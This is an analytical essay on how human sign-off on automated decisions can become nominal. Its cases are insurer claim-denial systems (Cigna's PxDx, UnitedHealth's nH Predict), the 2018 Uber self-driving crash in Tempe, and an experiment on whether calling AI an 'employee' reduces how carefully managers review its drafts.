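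The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna officials keep a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which the company will cover them. Software compares each claim with the list and flags mismatches for refusal, and a medical director then signs the refusals in batches. Former employees say the directors see no patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The records show more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

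Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that adds that most patients pay nothing extra and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". A doctor who signs without examining the claim gives up just as much control to a fixed list as to a trained model, even though the list is much simpler.

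An average time can mislead, because a few careful reviews could hide among thousands of quick clicks. But it also sets a limit. If a proper review takes five minutes, or 300 seconds, the share of claims that received one can't be higher than

1.2 / 300 = 0.4%

even if all the other claims took no time at all. That is at most 1,200 of the 300,000. The limit wouldn't apply if someone had read the files earlier, as may have happened with the Dutch bank's batches. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

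The people who write the list have much of the real authority. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. The saving was about $135 per refusal, but former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, proper review would have cost more than it saved, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors refused the claims without reviewing them.

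ProPublica doesn't describe any doctor who refused to sign. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Some executives wondered whether the system was legal, but a former official said the legal department approved it. A second Cigna doctor rejected Van Terheyden's appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside doctor overturned the denial seven months after the test.

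### UnitedHealth: a forecast and a target

UnitedHealth's case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans. The company's subsidiary naviHealth reviews whether patients still qualify for care in a skilled nursing facility, where many people recover after leaving the hospital. A model called nH Predict forecasts how long each patient will stay, based on similar past patients.

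UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn statements filed with it describe the approval chain. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stay. They can approve further coverage but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay meets Medicare's criteria, one of about 122 medical directors decides. Only the medical directors therefore have formal authority to refuse coverage. According to the company, they look at each patient's clinical information and don't rely on nH Predict.

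The company does acknowledge two uses of the forecast. Coordinators use it to help set the date of a patient's next review, but they have the final say. From 2019 until May 2023, staff who handled admission requests also ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director. UnitedHealth says the directors never relied on these reports to refuse care.

No figure like Cigna's 1.2 seconds has emerged for naviHealth. Andrea Vogler, who oversees the medical directors' training, describes an "individualized review" in her sworn statement but doesn't say how long one takes. The staffing alone doesn't rule out careful reviews. There are about 16 coordinators and admission reviewers for each director. If each referred one case a day, a director would have about half an hour per case, and if each referred four, about seven minutes.

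The more serious claim is that naviHealth's coordinators risked discipline if they missed a target for how closely rehab stays matched the forecast. The company's internal documents set the target for 2023 at within 1%, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), which relies on reporting by the health news site STAT. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, one patient could stay longer, but only if another left early.

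It may be hard to find out what happened to coordinators who disagreed with the forecast. A UnitedHealth personnel director stated under oath that personnel files generally contain only a broad code for a dismissal, such as "involuntary", and leave out managers' notes. A coordinator could have lost their job for approving too many days without the file showing that reason.

### How authority moves without a new rule

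Caseload puts a ceiling on how often the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can know the case. If a doctor has *T* hours for *n* cases and a proper review takes *t* hours, the share of cases the doctor can study is at most

*E* = *T* / (*n* × *t*)

The doctor who refused van Terheyden's claim rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months contain roughly 340 working hours, enough for 4,080 five-minute reviews, or 3.4% of those claims. Even if she had done nothing but review files, the list alone would have determined the outcome of at least 96.6% of them. A manager who sets a time limit shorter than *t* has the same effect, because the doctor can't finish a proper review of any case.

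A performance target can shift authority even when staff know the case well. A coordinator who is sure that a patient needs 24 days when the forecast is 20 is free to approve them. But the extra days count against the target, so it is safer for the coordinator to refer the case to a medical director, who has the right to refuse and has never met the patient. The target therefore influences which cases the director sees.

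Review dates also matter, because a patient can lose coverage only at a review. If each review had a 10% chance of ending in refusal, a patient with four reviews would face a 34% risk of losing coverage (1 − 0.9⁴). So a forecast that affects only when reviews happen could still change how long patients stay. The lawsuit may establish whether naviHealth's staff responded to these incentives.

### What the courts have decided so far

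Neither case has reached trial:

| | Company's account | Reported or alleged, but disputed | Court's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | PxDx speeds up payment and applies only after treatment | Doctors sign refusals without opening the file | If the allegations are true, PxDx breaks the plan's terms |
| UnitedHealth | The forecast helps set review dates, and only doctors refuse care | The forecast replaces doctors' judgment, and staff must keep close to it | The contract claims can proceed, and the role of nH Predict is still open |

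Both lawsuits depend heavily on what the insurers promised their customers. Cigna's plan required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors control it. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss. A judge at that stage mostly asks whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed the patients' direct claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again. Three patients lacked standing because a Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they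 had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can't tell from a doctor's signature on a refusal letter which process produced the refusal.

Two named patients remain in the case. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the patients' brief on class certification, which would let the patients sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

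In the UnitedHealth case, federal Medicare law blocked most of the claims, but the contract claims survived. The plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the model, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care (*Order*, 2026). The company doesn't have to reveal the source code.

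The order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the patients' account, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and its model at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

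### Why appeals are weak evidence

Potter traces the "90% error rate" mentioned in many articles about nH Predict to the patients' complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would recheck the other 99,800.

The 180 reversals would fit an error rate of 90% if the patients who appealed were a random sample, but they would fit an error rate of 10% equally well. At the lower rate, 10,000 refusals would be wrong, and 180 of those patients would have appealed and won, while 20 of the other 90,000 appealed and lost. This is plausible because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. A reversal may also mean only that the patient's doctor sent better paperwork the second time.

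Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so at least 9.6% of all refusals were overturned. That is a serious failure rate, but the figures don't show whether the 88% of refusals that nobody appealed were justified.

Low appeal rates also protect the insurer. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. For the nerve test, that would be about 890 appeals a year. Even if all of them succeeded, more than 16,900 refusals would stand.

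As at the loan office, a second review of a random sample would give a much better estimate. UnitedHealth says it offered the patients' lawyers records for such a sample, mainly so they could identify the staff involved, and got no answer.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Rules against signing without reading existed before these lawsuits. California's regulations already required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. Newer rules are more specific about software or about the individual doctor's part:

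| Rule | Requirement | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 (2024) | A licensed clinician decides on medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances | Which parts of the patient's file the clinician opened, and a reason specific to that patient |
| Arizona's HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent judgment | A separate entry for each refusal, with the software's recommendation and the director's own finding |
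| Medicare's WISeR pilot (2026) | A human clinician reviews every refusal | The clinician's name, the documents opened and the time spent on each |

All three require a review, so a signature alone wouldn't satisfy any of them. SB 1120 covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing that its system is only a list. However, state laws like these probably don't apply to nH Predict, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

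WISeR, which began on January 1, 2026, brings AI into traditional Medicare. Patients in six states now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private technology companies handle the requests. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. If patients appealed and won as often as in Medicare Advantage, companies would lose payment for only about one refusal in ten, so the penalty would do little to offset the incentive to refuse.

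By March, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals. In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released about 1,000 pages of records it had obtained by suing the government. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread delays and refusals, and reports of harm to patients.

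The pilot has reduced the care it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA* study which found that steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% relative to other states and other targeted services by about 20%. Most of these procedures have little value for most patients, so some of the reduction is probably welcome. But the totals don't show whether a clinician read the refused requests, or how many doctors stopped requesting approval.

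Because a log can't show whether a clinician read an open file, an insurer or regulator could also add a few refusals with obvious errors to the queue, such as one that overlooks a diagnosis on the file's first page. Someone would have to stop any signed test refusals before the letters went out. A clinician who reads the files and catches 80% of such errors would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), so five test cases would be enough to cast serious doubt on a clinician who signed them all.

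## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe: blame without control

The patients in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases are suing the companies, not the doctors who signed. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat, not her employer, Uber. The car was driving itself, and Uber had decided how it would brake and how many people would watch it. But the employee was streaming a television show on her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

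### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States without assigning blame or liability. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, a modified Volvo SUV, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a 49-year-old woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. She was Elaine Herzberg, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The car's data show how the software classified her:

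| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path, so the software plans to steer around it |
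| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path, but the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians who intend to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people do this, because it used motorized dummies to train its staff to watch for such pedestrians.

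The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

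Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

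### One operator and an unwatched camera

Uber called the employee a vehicle operator, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. During the trip, she looked down toward her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

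The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is people's tendency to pay less attention to automation that rarely fails, similar to what Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel". Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, 73 of them with this operator. According to the NTSB, research on monitoring automation for failures consistently shows that "humans are very poor at this task".

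Until the fall of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to note unusual events. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had also helped watch the road and would probably have noticed a colleague looking at a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that GM's affiliate Cruise used two people per car.

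A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone ban. With so few checks, many others probably went unnoticed. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

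### The consequences for the operator and for Uber

Uber suspended the operator after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with members of Herzberg's family.

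Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state. When the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had made several changes that the operator in Tempe couldn't have made herself. The cars drove no faster than 25 mph, with two people in each. Uber had removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system chimed and sent a report to a supervisor if an operator looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

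### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced a term that fits the loan officer who answers for a threshold someone else raised. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of "the nearest human operator", according to a course description from EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography.

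One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the valve had received the signal to close. Given this misleading information, the operators misread the situation and made the serious mistake of reducing the emergency cooling.

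Her other case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Airbus's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and the crew never regained control. Pilots who rely on autopilot at high altitude get little practice flying by hand there, so automation can weaken the skill they need when it fails.

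In both accidents the people at the controls made real errors, and the concept doesn't require them to be blameless. It applies when an explanation covers only their errors and leaves out whoever designed the panel or planned the training. The Tempe operator had more control than the crew at Three Mile Island, because she could see the road and touching the brake would have disengaged the software. The NTSB also attributed the crash to more than her errors, although the criminal case was only against her.

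### Comparing control with blame

| Party | Control held | Blame received |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Could brake or steer at any moment, but had no say over the braking rules or staffing | Probable cause, according to the NTSB; lost her job and pleaded guilty to a crime |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Set the braking rules, disabled Volvo's system, removed the second operator and held the camera footage | Contributing factor; lost permission to test in Arizona and faced no criminal charge |
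| Volvo | Built the emergency braking and enabled Uber to have it switch off | None from the NTSB |
| Arizona | Set the rules for testing on its roads | Contributing factor, for its transportation department's weak oversight |
| Elaine Herzberg | Chose where and when to cross | Contributing factor |

Uber had the most control, but the operator received the harshest punishment. An auditor can look for the same mismatch in any responsibility matrix by asking, for each row, whether the accountable person has the information to notice a problem, the skill to judge it, the time to respond and the power to stop the action.

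The operator had the power to brake in an emergency and three weeks of training, but she had time to brake only if she kept her eyes on the road, and she didn't know that the software was holding back the brakes. She had no power to set the braking rules or remove the second operator, so a manager should have been accountable for those decisions. A chart that combined all three decisions in a single row for "safe operation of the test car", with the operator marked as accountable, would have obscured these differences.

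Someone who lacks information, time, skill or the power to refuse can't reliably stop the action, so averaging the four would be a mistake. Suppose an auditor samples 100 of a loan officer's files and finds that the officer had enough information in 90, enough time in 50, the necessary skill in 90 and the power to refuse in 90. The average is 80, but the officer could have stopped at most 50 of the decisions. If no file had more than one gap, that number would be only 20.

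### Office workers who answer for AI decisions

In offices, the mismatch between blame and control is usually less dramatic. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used AI systems: six doctors, five bank and loan employees, and five people whose shifts, tasks or decisions the software guided. At the banks, software approved or refused loans and employees told the customers. Lee, Lee and Mutlu call such an employee an "explainer-of-record".

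One loan officer had two customers who were friends and in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologize. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed medical problems or natural disasters. The system did not seem to take these causes into account, and it gave the managers few ways to add this information or change the result. These employees could recognize an exception, but they lacked the information to explain the decision and the power to correct it.

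The doctors were in a better position because they made the final decision. Even so, a radiologist wanted the software to warn when poor scan quality might make its findings less reliable. The third group could sometimes depart from the system's recommendations, but doing so had a downside. For a recruiting director, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

The sample is small, and each of the three arrangements came from a different line of work, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the industry. The bank employees also mostly described awkward conversations, not punishment. Their experience supports the claim that people answer for decisions they don't control, but it doesn't show how often they take the blame when something goes seriously wrong.

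*The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić that found a similar duty to justify AI decisions in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. That duty tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer when employees couldn't keep learning from the people they were explaining decisions to. This is a practical reason for the lender to let its officers talk to applicants before it sends a refusal.

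Identifying who could have stopped a decision is harder when several AI agents work on it. SmarterArticles also describes a conceptual framework from the journal *Digital Society*, the "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of a workflow. At the lender, one agent might misread an applicant's salary, a second calculate a score from the wrong figure, and a third draft a refusal to match the score. The officer would see a consistent file, and everyone involved could blame an earlier step.

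Contracts tend to shift responsibility the other way, onto the end user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service for AI agents and found that they make users responsible for the output, however much the agent did on its own. The paper proposes recording who is responsible for starting an action, approving the plan, carrying it out and releasing the result. The lender could do this and apply the four-part test to each step, starting with the one where someone could have noticed the wrong salary.

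### When a human signature is worth keeping

There is still a good case for requiring someone to sign. People who may have to defend a decision have a reason to look at it carefully. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* refers to growing evidence that AI makes its users feel less responsible for the consequences. Victims also need someone to hold to account. Hu and colleagues argue that when harm results from the interaction of several companies' software, none of the parties may be culpable enough to blame. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

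The threat of dismissal deters carelessness only if someone is likely to notice it. Uber could fire an operator for using a phone, but it rarely checked. Suppose dismissal would cost an operator $40,000 and a supervisor reviews one shift in a thousand. Watching a show then has an expected cost of $40 per shift. Automatic reports to a supervisor, like those Uber introduced after the crash, make the same penalty far more likely, so it deters operators much more strongly.

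The signer also needs time to do the work, and caseload limits that time for programmers as it does for insurers' doctors. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe organizations that keep the same approval step even when AI agents write more software than anyone can check. The threat of punishment can make reviewers more careful, but it doesn't give them more time to check the work.

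Fear of blame can even make a reviewer less independent, because following the software may be safer, as Albright suggests it was for Kentucky's judges. To encourage careful review, the lender would have to question a reviewer who approves a case unread at least as strictly as one whose override turns out badly.

For victims, a signature helps if it adds a responsible person without releasing the company. An operator is unlikely to have enough money to compensate a family, and convicting one doesn't fix the braking software. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes having no one to blame for a harm from having no one aware, capable and motivated enough to prevent it. A signature can provide someone to blame without putting anyone in a position to prevent the harm. Uber did more to prevent harm after the crash, when it put a second person back in each car and allowed any employee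 in the unit to request that testing stop.

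## An experiment with "AI employees": who checks the work

Automation that rarely fails makes people less attentive, as the crash in Tempe showed. What a company calls its AI system may also affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers identical documents with planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had. On average, what managers were told made no clear difference. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their org charts, those told about an AI employee checked less thoroughly, asked for more help and felt less accountable than those told about an AI tool.

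### AI agents on the organization chart

Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance, about 85% of them in the United States. Of these, 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organization or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. This view may be even more common among executives, since Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 76% of them saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool.

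An "AI employee" usually runs on the same technology as any other AI agent, but the company has given it a standing role, with tasks, access to data and perhaps some authority to act. Wiles and colleagues invent one called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must sign off before any money leaves the company. The approval chain is the same as at the loan office.

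The 23% figure is probably too high for companies in general. The managers came from a paid network of experts, and about four in five used generative AI at least weekly. The question was also broad, covering any software on a chart that takes on "tasks or roles". The invented lender's credit manager could have answered yes, because the lender's responsibility matrix has a column for its AI drafter.

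### Three stories about the same drafts

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, which were job descriptions for HR managers and budgets for finance managers. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three stories:

- **AI tool:** the manager had recently started using an AI tool and had drafted the documents with it.
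- **AI employee:** ALEX-3, an AI system, had drafted them. It had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart.
- **Human employee:** Alex, a recent hire, had drafted them. Alex had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

The main measure of checking was an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of errors a manager found) and precision (the share of flagged passages that really were errors). Suppose the documents contain ten errors and a manager flags five passages, four of them correctly. Recall is 0.4, precision is 0.8, and

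F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53

Afterwards, managers could ask for another reviewer. They also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

### The average effect and the headlines

The table compares the AI employee story with the AI tool story, for all managers and for those whose companies list AI agents:

| Measure | All: AI tool | All: change with AI employee | AI on chart: AI tool | AI on chart: change with AI employee |
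|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Share of errors found | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another review, with a stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to self | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across all managers, none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the change in F1 score runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely, but a fall of up to 8% is still possible.

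Much of the coverage left out that the 18% drop in errors caught applies only to companies with AI on their organization charts. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, wrote that "people caught 18% fewer errors" when the work came from an AI employee. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also described the effect as if it applied to everyone. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where three of the four researchers work, gives the 18% figure without mentioning the limit.

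The size of the effect also varies between accounts. The March 2026 version of the paper reports a 16% fall, and so does the July version, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Heil (2026), in a blog post also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gives 17% from a newer version. The 16% is the fall in the F1 score (0.069 out of 0.44), not in the share of errors found, which fell by about 19% in the March version. BCG doesn't explain its 18%, but the difference is too small to matter.

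Managers missed most of the errors however the work was described to them. Even the AI tool group in the full sample found only 41%. The time limit may explain some of the misses, but for a company that relies on a manager's signature to catch mistakes, missed errors are a bigger problem than what it calls the software.

### Neither a tool nor a subordinate

Wiles compares the AI tool to a spreadsheet. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks they made it, but if everyone called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company where this seems to have happened. Its staff call their AI agent Kevin, and when something goes wrong they ask why Kevin made a mistake.

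Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge". Managers assign some of the responsibility to the AI system, but the company can't discipline it, so the consequences still fall on people. Among managers with AI on their charts, those who heard the AI employee story gave the system about 27 of the 100 points and themselves about 42. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager keeps formal authority, while some real authority may move to the drafter.

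The human employee story didn't have this effect. In the same group of companies, managers who believed a person had written the drafts scored slightly higher on F1 than those in the AI tool group and asked for fewer extra reviews. So managers weren't simply treating ALEX-3 as they would treat any subordinate. Another difference appears in *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), where one participant said that people take the time to help a struggling junior colleague, but when an agent needs help, they complain that it was supposed to bring value.

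The advantage of the human label is less certain than some reports suggest. In the full sample, the average F1 scores for human and AI tool drafts were practically identical, although HCAMag writes that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny. The paper's formal comparison between the AI employee and the human employee adds little independent evidence because it uses the same statistical model as the main analysis with a different baseline. The estimates for companies with AI on their charts are therefore the same.

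### Asking for another review

In the AI tool group, 98% of managers asked for another reviewer when doing so was free, but only 45% did when it was "costly". The "costly" request was in effect a bet on their own performance. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had.

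The 98% figure should concern any company where employees can pass work on without any disadvantage to themselves. A loan officer who sends every doubtful file to a senior colleague looks careful, while the colleague does the extra work. The request also protects the officer. According to Heil, the newest version of the paper notes that asking "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". That version calls the behavior a "hot potato" effect.

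But on a kinder reading of the bet, managers in companies with AI on their organization charts may have known that their review was poor. Managers who had checked badly were supposed to ask for help, and the AI employee story made requests in these companies match performance better. However, most managers probably found fewer than half of the errors, so almost any increase in requests would have improved the match.

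Whether the extra reviews make up for the weaker checking depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. Suppose there are 100 errors and the second reviewer finds 37% of whatever the first one missed. With the AI tool story, the manager finds 37 errors and passes on half of the work:

37 + 63 × 0.50 × 0.37 = 49 errors found

With the AI employee story, the manager finds 30 and passes on 72% of the work:

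30 + 70 × 0.72 × 0.37 = 49 errors found

Under these assumptions, the company catches as many errors as before but pays for 22 more reviews per 100. If the second reviewer also hears that an AI employee did the work, and therefore finds only 30% of the remaining errors, the number caught falls to 45. It would fall further if the second reviewer assumed that the first had already checked everything, or if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

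An auditor who looked only at the event log could see more files with two signatures and conclude that oversight was stronger, even though each person might be checking less. The auditor should therefore find out how many errors the second reviewer caught that the first could have seen. If there are many, the first reviewer is passing files on without properly checking them.

### How much weight the result can bear

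The striking figures come from a small group, the managers whose companies have AI on their charts. If they returned at the same rate as the others, there were about 190 of them, or just over 60 per story. Their reaction differed fairly clearly from other managers' on review requests, where chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 times. For the F1 score, chance would produce such a difference about once in 30 times, and the evidence for a difference on accountability is weaker still.

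The researchers may also have found this group only after comparing several. They registered their plans before the experiment, but *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the public entry, doesn't mention a comparison by organization chart. The full analysis plan isn't public, and Heil notes that this comparison wasn't the main one planned. The paper reports splitting the managers in four ways: by organization chart, AI use, industry and company size. If none of these mattered and the four were independent, there would be a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one would look significant for a given measure. However, several measures moved in the direction the theory predicts, which makes pure luck a less convincing explanation.

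**Companies decided for themselves whether to list AI on their charts.** The researchers randomized only which story managers read, so they can't tell whether listing AI agents makes managers respond to the label or whether companies that list them differ in some other way. Differences in company size, industry or managers' own AI use did not produce the same pattern. The paper reports no similar check for seniority, although respondents from companies with AI on their charts were more often middle managers (43% against 30%) and less often executives. Middle managers may be more used to sending work up to someone else.

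**The stories differed in more than the label.** Managers had "recently" started using the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may check a new tool more closely, whatever it is called. But the human Alex had also been there for six months and got no less scrutiny, so familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation. About a fifth of the AI tool group couldn't correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, which would tend to hide a real effect.

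The task was short and artificial. Managers had no record of how often ALEX-3 made mistakes, and their careers were not at stake. In a real job, they might check more carefully after a few embarrassing errors, or less carefully after months of good drafts.

Most of the researchers work for BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on how to adopt AI and so benefits from attention to the subject. The paper reports in its introduction that it found no average effect, and the exaggeration is mainly in the publicity. In a summary of the experiment, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that humanizing AI can erode "professional identity and trust". In the March paper, the evidence on those points comes from survey correlations, and the experiment found no effect on managers' worries about job security. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) similarly reports that managers were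 13% more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when leaders framed AI as people.

The experiment is a good reason to test what effect a label has in a particular company, but it isn't enough to predict the result.

### When the chart changes the work

If the subgroup result is real, an organization chart can influence how people use the authority it records, although people who map decision rights usually treat the chart as only a description. For example, if the lender added its AI drafter to the chart to make the drafter's role more visible, its officers might check the drafts less, even though their right to approve or refuse a loan was unchanged.

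The experiment also distinguishes checking AI's work less carefully from wanting to give AI more power. Researchers asked managers how much decision authority an assistant like theirs should have. In the AI tool group, about 41% would let it make at least some decisions without human intervention. That share was about 6 points higher in the AI employee group, which was not a significant difference, and about 25 points higher in the human employee group. Managers were much more willing to give a person formal authority for the same work. An auditor who asked them only whether AI should make decisions would miss the change in how they reviewed its work.

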